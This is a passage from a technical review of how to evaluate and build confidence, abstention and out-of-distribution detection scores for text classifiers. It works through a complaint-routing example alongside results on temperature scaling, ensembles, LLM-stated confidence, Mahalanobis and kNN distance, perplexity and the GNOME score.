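A has the better ranking and the lower AUGRC, but B has the lower AURC. Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method with higher accuracy and a better ranking had the worse AURC, largely because it made a few of its 446 errors with high confidence. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Customers who choose the categories for their own complaints probably mislabel some too.

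They also compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six. To check whether this was due to chance in the test data, they ranked the scores again on 500 bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the test set, and the rankings for each measure were stable. We don't know how often the choice of measure would matter for text classifiers. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), which covers both vision and language, notes that few studies have examined abstention under distribution shift, and that those have mostly looked at semantic shift.

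The arithmetic applies to text as well as images, so AUGRC is the better single number for comparing scores across all coverage levels. It would be the wrong basis for choosing between A and B if the operator intended to answer only 40% of complaints. AUGRC and AURC also treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in the cost of their errors, and that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order to a cost-based measure. For a router that sometimes sends urgent fraud complaints to the wrong department, the evaluator should weight errors by cost or report the costly ones separately.

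### Why unrelated datasets make an easy test

Most tests of OOD detection for text use pairs of datasets. The evaluator trains a classifier on one dataset, mixes test texts from that dataset with texts from the other, and checks whether the detector can tell them apart. When the datasets are unrelated, as with film reviews and factual questions, they differ in subject, length and style, and a detector can succeed by picking up any of these differences. Texts separated only by time, such as complaints from two successive years, have much more in common. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (2023) partly addresses this by grouping its test data into near, far and distinct sets according to their similarity to the training domain.

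Pairing unrelated datasets also hides the difference between the two positive labels. A film-review classifier has no correct answer for a factual question, so every text from the second dataset also counts as an error. The router in the example labels 84% of later complaints correctly, so the two labels differ for most of them.

*Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (Darrin, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) broadened this kind of test with MILTOOD-C. Earlier benchmarks mostly used English datasets with up to five classes. MILTOOD-C combines 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with 2 to 150 classes, into about 180 pairs. It leaves out changes of language because every method detected them easily. The additional classes and languages make the test more like real use, and older methods tended to do worse on it.

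However, the positive class is still "from the other dataset". One pair uses SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, as the training data and IMDB film reviews as the OOD data. Both tasks are to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so a classifier trained on SST2 may label many IMDB reviews correctly, yet a perfect detector would have to flag them all. The best method in the study has an average AUROC of 0.99, with an FPR95 of 0.02. This is strong evidence that it can tell datasets apart, but the router example shows that a detector can have an AUROC of 1.0 for identifying inputs from the later period and only 0.59 for identifying errors. Darrin and colleagues warn that their detector can remove inputs that the classifier would have handled well.

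### Reporting results by period

To test whether a detector will work on later texts, the evaluator should use a time-ordered split and fix the classifier, the score and the threshold before looking at the later labels. The evaluator should then report accuracy, error AUROC, and coverage and selective risk at the fixed threshold for each period separately, all with confidence intervals. In the invented results below, the threshold comes from separate calibration data and gives 80% coverage in the training period. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals for samples of this size.

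| | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| **Held-out texts (errors)** | 1,000 (80) | 1,000 (160) |
| **Accuracy** | 92% (90–94%) | 84% (82–86%) |
| **Error AUROC** | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |
| **Coverage** | 80% (77–82%) | 72% (69–75%) |
| **Selective risk** | 3.0% (2.0–4.4%) | 7.5% (5.8–9.7%) |

The router abstains more often in the later period, but the answers it does give are wrong more than twice as often as before. The small fall in AUROC could be due to chance. Selective risk would have risen even if AUROC had not changed, because there are twice as many errors to catch. An evaluator who reported only AUROC would have missed most of the deterioration.

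Accuracy alone would also have been a poor guide. Herzog and colleagues compared malware classifiers over 30 months. Before each month, they set the threshold for abstaining using earlier, unlabelled scores. They measured F1, which combines the share of malicious apps that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most classifiers, abstaining lowered F1 on the apps they still classified.

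An area such as AURC or AUGRC can supplement these figures but not replace them. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a good area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, and still be worse at the 80% the operator wants. Some papers, such as *ShiftGuard* (2026), report selective risk at fixed coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. This is useful for comparing scores, but it requires a different threshold for each test set, so it doesn't show what happens when an operator keeps the same threshold.

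Periods should not be pooled into one curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns of a similar problem in cross-validation, where pooling predictions from differently calibrated models can give an AURC far from the average of the separate AURCs. Pooling periods can also make a score look better just because it separates the periods, as happened with the perfect period detector.

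Bootstrap resampling can provide the intervals. The evaluator draws a sample of the same size from a period's texts, with replacement, and recalculates every measure. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval for each measure. If some customers have sent several complaints, the evaluator should draw customers rather than complaints. To compare two scores, the evaluator should apply both to each resample and record the difference. Bootstrapping doesn't capture variation between training runs, which Herzog and colleagues addressed by repeating their experiments with five random seeds. The width of an interval depends more on the number of errors than on the number of texts. With only 20 errors among 1,000 texts, the interval around an AUROC of 0.80 would run from about 0.68 to 0.92.

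An evaluation needs to state how it handles tied scores. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group, so the order of the texts in the file has no effect. Rounding can create ties. Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax probabilities close to 1 were often rounded to exactly 1, which erased the order among the most confident predictions. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, the error AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers.

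The labels for each period have to come from a random sample of all its texts. If clerks check only the complaints on which the router abstained, they won't learn how many of its answers were wrong and can't calculate selective risk. The labelling rules should also stay the same, because a change in the instructions to annotators can look like a change in the classifier's accuracy. For this reason, *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) used datasets collected and labelled uniformly over long periods.

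## Scores from the classifier's own confidence

The easiest way to flag likely errors is to compute a score from the logits or probabilities that the classifier already produces. This requires no access to the training data and often no extra computation. However, the score can catch an error only if the output indicates some uncertainty about the wrong label, and temporal shift can cause confident errors.

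### Four scores from one set of logits

Suppose a version of the complaint router has three labels, debt collection, credit reporting and credit card, and gives a complaint the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. In the table, zₖ is the logit and pₖ the probability of label k, and p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest probabilities.

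| Score | Formula | More suspect when | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (14, 11, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum probability** | p₁ | low | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Margin** | p₁ − p₂ | low | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| **Entropy** | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | high | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| **Energy** | −log Σ exp(zₖ) | high | −4.07 | −14.07 |

If the probabilities were exactly right for every text, the label would be wrong with probability 1 − p₁, and no other score could rank errors better on average. The other three scores can therefore help only by compensating for inaccurate probabilities. With two labels, margin and entropy rank texts in the same order as maximum probability, but with three or more the orders can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but the first is more suspect by margin (0 against 0.25) and the second is more suspect by entropy (1.04 against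 0.69).

Energy differs because it depends on the overall size of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out in the softmax but lowers the energy by 10. Energy could therefore help if unfamiliar texts produce small logits for every label, which the softmax would hide. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested a similar score, K/(K + Σ exp(zₖ)) for K labels, because softmax probabilities tend to saturate and logits might be more informative on OOD data. This score ranks texts exactly as energy does when the list of labels is fixed.

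Energy is a poor measure of ambiguity, though. A complaint with logits 14, 14 and 10 has an energy of −14.7, so it looks much safer than the complaint with logits 4, 1 and 0. Yet the router gives its top two labels equal probability and has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

### Temperature scaling

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that it is right about 94% of the time when its confidence is 0.94. Neural networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

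p = softmax(z / T)

At T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the maximum probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The predicted label stays the same because the order of the logits does not change. As *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) describes, the developer chooses the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p over the calibration data, where p is the probability given to the correct label. For example, if 100 calibration complaints all have the logits 4, 1 and 0, and the correct label is the first for 74 of them, the second for 16 and the third for 10, the best T is about 2.

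The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. In the example, temperature scaling reduces ECE from about 0.20 to almost zero, but it does not separate the 74 correct labels from the 26 errors, because all 100 predictions still have the same score.

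With two labels, dividing the logits by a temperature T cannot change how examples rank by maximum probability, but with more labels it can change the ranking slightly. For example, at T = 1, a complaint with logits 2.6, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.931, just below the 0.936 of a complaint with logits 4, 1 and 0. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.78 and 0.74, so the order reverses.

Such reversals matter little in practice. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, and temperature scaling cut its average ECE from 0.107 to 0.037. On MNLI, a three-label task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, AURC barely changed, from 0.1446 to 0.1441. On SQuAD 2.0, a two-label task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, it stayed at 0.3186. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*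 (2025) found the same with images. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not bring the ranking closer to a perfect one, whereas ensembles improved the ranking.

A new temperature changes how many texts pass a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, BERT answered 47% of the SQuAD questions before temperature scaling and none afterwards. An operator who fits a new temperature therefore has to choose the threshold again.

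A temperature fitted on old data may also be wrong for new data. Hossain and colleagues tested their MNLI classifier on three other inference datasets. Scaling lowered its ECE from 0.07 to 0.018 on SNLI, whose sentence pairs are similar to MNLI's, but only from 0.31 to 0.23 on HANS and from 0.42 to 0.34 on ANLI, which contain pairs designed to defeat common shortcuts. The scaled classifier was still badly overconfident on these two harder sets.

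### Dropout, ensembles and disagreement

The scores so far come from a single run of the classifier. Other methods compare the results of several variants. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs each text through the network M times and averages the probabilities. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several classifiers trained from different random starting points.

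The averaged probabilities can go into the formulas for maximum probability, margin and entropy, but not into the one for energy, which needs logits. The runs also provide a measure of disagreement, the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters:

mutual information = entropy of the average probabilities − average entropy of the individual runs

Suppose two routers each assign probabilities (0.5, 0.5) to the two possible labels for a complaint. The average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.69. Each router's own entropy is also 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. For another complaint, one router gives (0.95, 0.05) and the other gives (0.05, 0.95). The average is again (0.5, 0.5), but each router's own entropy is 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49.

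The first complaint illustrates data uncertainty, which comes from the text itself. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of "apple", which can mean a fruit or a company. If the text does not make clear which is meant, training on more texts will not help. The second complaint illustrates model uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data, so equally good classifiers give different answers. In theory, model uncertainty should be high on unfamiliar texts. Hu and colleagues caution that there is no clear boundary between the two kinds. When Ulmer and colleagues examined individual sentences, most of the total uncertainty appeared to be data uncertainty.

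An ensemble of five classifiers takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained classifier but runs it M times on each text. UAT-LITE, the dropout method that Hossain and colleagues propose, took 1,427 milliseconds for a batch of 32 texts with ten runs, compared with 63 for ordinary BERT. Temperature scaling added less than one millisecond.

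Using a smaller second model can reduce the computation an ensemble needs. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions. They added the two models' logits, with one weight per model, and a few hundred labelled calibration examples were enough to fit the weights. On ARC-C, a set of difficult science questions, the large model had an ECE of 13.1%. An ensemble of two large models reduced it to 10.1%, temperature scaling alone to 4.4% and the mixed pair to 3.9%. Most of the pair's advantage over the ensemble probably comes from its fitted weights, which act as temperatures, because the ensemble had no such weights. These results are about calibration on familiar data, so they do not show that the pair ranks errors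 better than temperature scaling does.

### Does the extra computation catch more errors?

The standard comparison for text, *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022), tested maximum probability against Monte Carlo dropout, label smoothing (training on softened labels to curb overconfidence) and separately trained models that predict whether an answer is correct. It used BERT and 17 datasets for natural language inference, duplicate detection and question answering, and scored each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Its OOD tests used other datasets for the same task.

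No method consistently and considerably beat maximum probability. On the inference datasets, dropout improved the area under the curve by an average of 0.28 points in distribution and by even less out of distribution. On duplicate-detection datasets built to mislead the classifier, dropout made it 1.76 points worse. Varshney and colleagues attribute such losses to averaging runs that are individually inaccurate.

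Later results are similar. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested it on restaurant reviews. Over five training runs, AURC in excess of that of a perfect ranking averaged 11.8 for maximum probability, 12.9 for temperature scaling and 10.0 for Monte Carlo dropout. The gap between dropout and maximum probability was smaller than the standard deviation of either. Ulmer and colleagues obtained the best overall results with pretrained models and ensembles, but found that more training data sometimes made uncertainty estimates on OOD data worse. Training a router on more complaints from the same old period may therefore not make its confidence more reliable on new ones.

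UAT-LITE tries to use disagreement inside the network instead of only at its output. It runs the network repeatedly with dropout and measures how much the vector for each token (a word or word piece) varies. To reduce the influence of unstable tokens, it then multiplies the attention scores, which control how much the tokens influence one another, by exp(−λu), where u is that variation and λ is a fixed penalty. Hossain and colleagues report AURC on four OOD datasets, the last of which consists of film reviews. A random ranking would have an AURC about equal to the error rate.

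| Dataset | Error rate of plain BERT | AURC: plain BERT | AURC: temperature scaling | AURC: Monte Carlo dropout | AURC: UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HANS** | 0.519 | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| **ANLI** | 0.689 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| **SNLI** | 0.319 | 0.177 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| **IMDb** | 0.172 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.069 |

UAT-LITE was no better than plain BERT on any of the four. Hossain and colleagues still consider UAT-LITE with temperature scaling their most reliable configuration, partly because it tends to answer more texts at a fixed threshold. An operator could get the same coverage by lowering the threshold.

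Results differ much more between datasets than between methods. On SNLI and IMDb, abstaining when the maximum probability was low removed many errors. On HANS and ANLI, maximum probability ranked errors slightly worse than chance. On ANLI, BERT classified 31% of all pairs correctly, but only 27% of those on which its confidence was at least 0.9. The choice among these scores therefore matters less than whether the classifier's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

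### When a large language model is the classifier

A prompted model can provide confidence in three main ways. The most direct is the probability of each label. The developer numbers the labels in the prompt, tells the model to reply with a number, and reads the probabilities of the possible first tokens. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a system that does this and sends texts to human annotators when the largest probability is below a threshold. The system's labels were less accurate when the model could reason before answering.

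Some commercial interfaces now return such probabilities directly. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested three "decision models", which take a closed list of options and return a probability for each. They note that providers of closed systems do not document how the probabilities are computed.

The second way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for one. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) uses a prompt that contains the text and one possible label. The model outputs a number from 0 to 100 for how likely that label is to be correct, and the confidence score is the average over several replies.

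The third way is to run the prompt several times with random sampling and measure agreement, the share of replies that give the most common label. Language models have a known bias toward whichever option comes first. The developer can detect this bias by reordering the options between runs, but not by repeating an identical prompt. With three labels and three runs, each label can appear once in each position. The developer then counts the answers by label name rather than position. *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (2025) instead measures agreement across rewordings of the input. It also reports some evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to wording, in which case high agreement would be more common.

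*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these methods on four classification datasets covering sentiment, product search and question topics. The figures are averages for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cost is relative to predicting the label alone.

| Source of confidence | Error AUROC | ECE | Cost |
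|---|---|---|---|
| **Label-token probability** | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| **Stated confidence** | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| **Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels** | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| **Stated confidence, averaged over four replies** | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| **Agreement among four replies** | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| **Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities** | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |
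| **Random numbers** | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0× |

All the methods detected errors poorly, and agreement was the worst even though it cost four times as much as the label alone. Random numbers had a lower ECE than five of the six methods, which is another reason not to choose an error detector by its calibration.

Stated confidence also takes very few values. On one sentiment dataset, Qwen3-32B used only eight, and more than half of its replies gave a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the texts gave 97.9% accuracy, but the next available threshold, which brought accuracy above 98%, required rejecting 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues get a finer score by averaging over the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each. With this score, rejecting 28.1% was enough for 98% accuracy.

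The ranking of methods may not carry over to other prompts. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in which they read its token probability. Token probability had an average error AUROC of 0.57 when read after the bare question, well below the 0.70 of stated confidence, but 0.76 when read in the prompt that had produced the answer. Developers should therefore read label probabilities in the same prompt they use for classification, and test the alternatives on their own labelled texts.

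Some models' confidence gives no useful signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AlpaCare-7B, a medical model, labelled 5.4% of cases correctly on one task when the score came from its logits. Its ECE was 0.91, so it was almost certain of nearly every wrong answer.

### When a word changes its association

Suppose that in the router's training data, the word "settlement" appeared almost only in complaints about offers from debt collectors. Some years later, a credit bureau agrees to compensate the victims of a data breach, and customers write, "I still haven't received my settlement." The router gives this complaint the logits 4, 1 and 0 for debt collection, credit reporting and credit card, as it would have in the training period. A confidence of 94% in debt collection was reasonable then, but the correct label is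 now credit reporting.

Maximum probability, margin, entropy and energy depend only on the logits, so none of them changes when the logits stay the same. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 74%, but it also does this for real complaints about debt collectors that have the same logits. Five routers trained on the same old complaints will all have learned the old association, so in an ensemble they will probably all give the wrong label. BERT's errors in the HANS test probably had a similar cause. Sentence pairs with many words in common were probably labeled "follows" in training, and BERT relied on this overlap in a test where it was misleading.

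A completely new word may do less harm to the confidence score. The router has learned no strong association for it, so the label depends on the other words, and confidence will be low if they favor different labels. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) found that comment-moderation classifiers trained before the pandemic lost accuracy when COVID-19 stories brought new vocabulary. The drop in accuracy does not measure how many of those errors the classifiers made with high confidence.

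A large language model can avoid the "settlement" error if its pretraining text or prompt covers the data breach. Otherwise, repeating or reordering the prompt will mostly reproduce the same outdated answer. Some evidence suggests that scores from repeated prompting become less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the stated confidence of the replies that agreed on the most common answer. Before any training to improve calibration, the ECE of this average was 17.6% in distribution and 30.5% out of distribution.

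Correcting such errors requires lowering confidence on the affected texts. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) does this for question answering, using a second model that predicts how long a fact is likely to remain true. Lowering confidence in answers that were probably outdated improved calibration more than lowering it uniformly. A router would need comparable information about which words had changed their associations, which its own logits cannot provide.

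## Scores from distance and likelihood

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data a text is, regardless of the label the classifier gives it. Two texts with identical logits can therefore have different novelty scores. Suppose the complaint router turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers, from which a linear layer computes a logit for each of three labels. The logits depend on at most three directions in that vector space, so a complaint can be unusual in any of the other 765 without changing its logits. Distance scores use all 768 dimensions. Likelihood scores come from a separate language model and don't involve the classifier.

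### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score is the distance from a text to the nearest class, scaled by how much the training texts normally vary. The developer computes it in four steps:

1. Run every training text x through the encoder and keep its vector h(x).
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
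4. For a new text, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

score(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary a lot. Suppose each vector has two independent numbers with variances 4 and 1, and there is one class, with mean (0, 0). The point (4, 0) has a squared distance of 4²/4 + 0²/1 = 4, and the point (2, 2) has 2²/4 + 2²/1 = 5. So (2, 2) is more suspect, even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance (2.8 against 4). If the router also has a class with mean (6, 0), the score of (4, 0) falls to (−2)²/4 = 1, while that of (2, 2) stays at 5.

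All classes share one covariance matrix because estimating a separate one for each would need too much data. With 768 numbers per vector, a covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 768 training texts. This approach assumes that every class forms a single cloud of the same shape. AdaptiveGuard, a safety filter for language models, also uses Mahalanobis distance.

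### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The developer scales every vector to length 1, finds the k training texts closest to the new one, and takes the distance to the k-th. For vectors of length 1,

distance² = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity)

so a k-th neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.92 gives a distance of 0.4, and one with a similarity of 0.5 gives a distance of 1.

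Suppose half of the router's credit card complaints are about fees and half are about fraud, and the two groups lie far apart. The class mean falls between them, perhaps where there are no complaints. A new text near that mean has a small Mahalanobis distance but no close neighbours, so only kNN would flag it.

A small k makes the score sensitive to stray training texts. With k = 1, a single insurance claim misfiled under credit cards can make later insurance claims look familiar, while with k = 10 it takes ten. The operator must also store every training vector, about 300 megabytes for 100,000 complaints, while Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix.

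### Perplexity

The usual likelihood score is perplexity. The developer trains a language model on texts from the old period, with no labels, and computes how well it predicts each new text. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})] / T)

If the model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. High perplexity suggests that a text is out-of-distribution. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses the reciprocal of this formula, so low values suggest it instead. The paper also tried the probability of the whole text, without normalizing by the number of tokens T, but found it highly sensitive to length.

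Perplexity averages over tokens, so a single new word affects it less in a longer text. A text of 20 tokens, each with probability 1/4, has a perplexity of 4. If one token instead has a probability of 1/4,096, perplexity rises to 5.7. In a text of 200 tokens, the same change raises it only to 4.1. A long complaint that mentions a new kind of account once may therefore look ordinary.

### Layer, pooling and fine-tuning

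Perplexity needs only a language model, but distance scores also depend on how the developer gets one vector per text. An encoder such as RoBERTa produces a vector for every token at every layer, so the developer must choose a layer and a way to combine the token vectors, known as pooling. A common choice is to use only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) take this vector from the second-to-last layer in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) take it from the last layer in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*.

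Another option is to average the token vectors. Chen and colleagues tried this with Mahalanobis distance on a RoBERTa encoder that they had not fine-tuned. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution texts and measured the share of OOD texts that the detector missed. Averaging over the tokens of the first and last layers, instead of using the marker, cut this share from 70.7% to 47.5% for texts from new classes but raised it from 29.9% to 36.0% for texts with a background shift, which is a change in style or source.

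The choice between the classifier's fine-tuned encoder and a copy not trained on the task has the largest effect. Which encoder works better depends on the kind of shift, and so does whether likelihood or confidence works better.

### Likelihood compared with confidence

In 2021, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compared perplexity with maximum probability on 14 pairs of datasets. For each pair, it fine-tuned RoBERTa as the classifier and GPT-2, a language model of similar size, on the training texts. In two pairs, the OOD texts belonged to classes held out of training, which is a semantic shift. Maximum probability detected these texts better, with an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.602 for perplexity on HuffPost headlines and 0.888 against 0.754 on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was better on 11 of the other 12 pairs, which were mostly background shifts, such as film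 reviews against reviews of local businesses.

The paper explains this with its split of a text into semantic features s and background features b. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

because p(b | y) is the same for every label. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore can't respond to a background shift. The likelihood p(x) = p(s) p(b) responds to both kinds, but when most features are background, their ordinary variation can drown out a change in the few semantic ones.

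The paper also reports changes in accuracy for the background pairs, and these figures are more useful for abstaining. Five of the 12 are below. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and the others are natural language inference datasets.

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2 → Yelp** | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
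| **Yelp → SST-2** | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| **SNLI → MNLI** | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 |
| **RTE → SNLI** | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
| **MNLI → RTE** | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |

Perplexity separated Yelp from SST-2 almost perfectly, yet the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp. An operator who abstained on everything perplexity flagged would discard labels that were right 94.4% of the time. Over all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy loss and AUROC is only about 0.2 for perplexity, compared with about 0.8 for confidence. Twelve pairs built from six datasets are a small sample, and the accuracy changes for RTE are rough because it has two labels while the other inference datasets have three. Still, confidence was the weaker detector of a new source largely because it stayed high where the classifier still worked. The paper suggests that adapting the classifier may be a better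 response to background shift than detecting the shift.

Perplexity also fails on some kinds of shift. The paper tested both scores on modified versions of MNLI, including one that added "and true is true" five times to a passage. On that version, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, far worse than chance. Language models give high probability to repetition, so the altered passages looked more normal than the originals. A complaint router that uses perplexity could similarly treat an unusual complaint as normal if the customer repeats the same demand in every paragraph.

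Perplexity distinguished HANS, the set of misleading sentence pairs, from MNLI much better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.550. But HANS sentences come from templates, which probably makes them easy to recognise. BERT also labelled nearly half of the HANS pairs correctly in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, so flagging the whole set would catch the errors but also flag almost as many correct answers.

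### How fine-tuning changes the distances

The 2021 comparison left out distance scores. Uppaal and colleagues tested them with RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on the task. The AUROCs below are for three of their nine pairs. 20 Newsgroups is a set of forum posts sorted by topic, and the HuffPost test again uses headlines from held-out classes.

| In-distribution → OOD | Mahalanobis, not fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | kNN, not fine-tuned | kNN, fine-tuned |
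|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 Newsgroups → RTE** | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| **IMDB → SST-2** | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| **HuffPost → held-out HuffPost classes** | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

Without fine-tuning, both scores detected OOD texts nearly perfectly whenever those texts came from another dataset. When the OOD texts came from the same news site as the in-distribution texts, Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing, and fine-tuning helped.

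The geometry of the vectors explains the reversal. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's vectors for HuffPost headlines form one tight cluster, with the class means only 3° apart on average and each headline about 9° from the mean of its own class. A headline from a new class lands in the same cluster. After one pass of fine-tuning, the class means are 89° apart, and headlines that fit no class tend to fall between them. But fine-tuning also pulls texts from a different dataset, which used to form their own cluster, towards the existing classes. Further training makes these texts harder to detect. For RTE against 20 Newsgroups, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance under one training method fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten.

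Training only the linear layer on a fixed encoder would preserve the original vectors but make the classifier much less accurate. In experiments by Uppaal and colleagues, the best classifier of this kind was 61% accurate after 100 passes over the data, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten. It is better to fine-tune the classifier as usual and run an unchanged copy of the encoder to produce the original vectors.

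Chen and colleagues did this with a combined score called GNOME. They compute a text's Mahalanobis distance under both the original and the fine-tuned encoder. They standardise each distance by subtracting its average on in-distribution validation texts and dividing by its standard deviation there, then average the two results. Suppose validation complaints have an average distance of 770 under both encoders, with a standard deviation of 40 under the original and 200 under the fine-tuned one. A complaint with distances of 850 under the original encoder and 870 under the fine-tuned one then has standardised distances of 2 and 0.5, and a combined score of 1.25. Averaging the raw distances would have given the fine-tuned encoder more influence because its distances vary more.

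GNOME was tested on four background shifts and four sets of held-out classes. The table gives the average share of OOD texts that each detector missed when it accepted 95% of the in-distribution texts.

| Score | Background shift | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum probability** | 88.9% | 56.9% |
| **Perplexity** | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| **Mahalanobis, not fine-tuned** | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| **Mahalanobis, fine-tuned** | 81.0% | 33.9% |
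| **GNOME** | 36.9% | 36.1% |

GNOME is nearly as good as the better encoder in each column, and it needs only one extra run of the encoder per text. An ensemble of five fine-tuned models, scored by Mahalanobis distance, missed 80.6% of the texts with a background shift. Combining the two encoders is a sensible default for detecting novelty when an operator can't predict which kind of shift will come. But GNOME still misses more than a third of the OOD texts, which is a lot, and it did worse with a larger version of RoBERTa.

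Chen and colleagues studied what fine-tuning removes by checking how well the vectors still encoded sentence length and word order during training on SST-2. This information faded as the encoder lost its ability to detect IMDB reviews. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so much of the original encoder's success on this pair may come from length alone. Length has little to do with whether the classifier labels a text correctly. In the 2021 comparison, a classifier trained on SST-2 lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on IMDB. Chen and colleagues defend rejecting such texts as a cautious policy because accuracy tends to drop significantly under background shift. In the 2021 comparison, however, accuracy rose on three of the 12 background pairs and fell by less than two points on two more.

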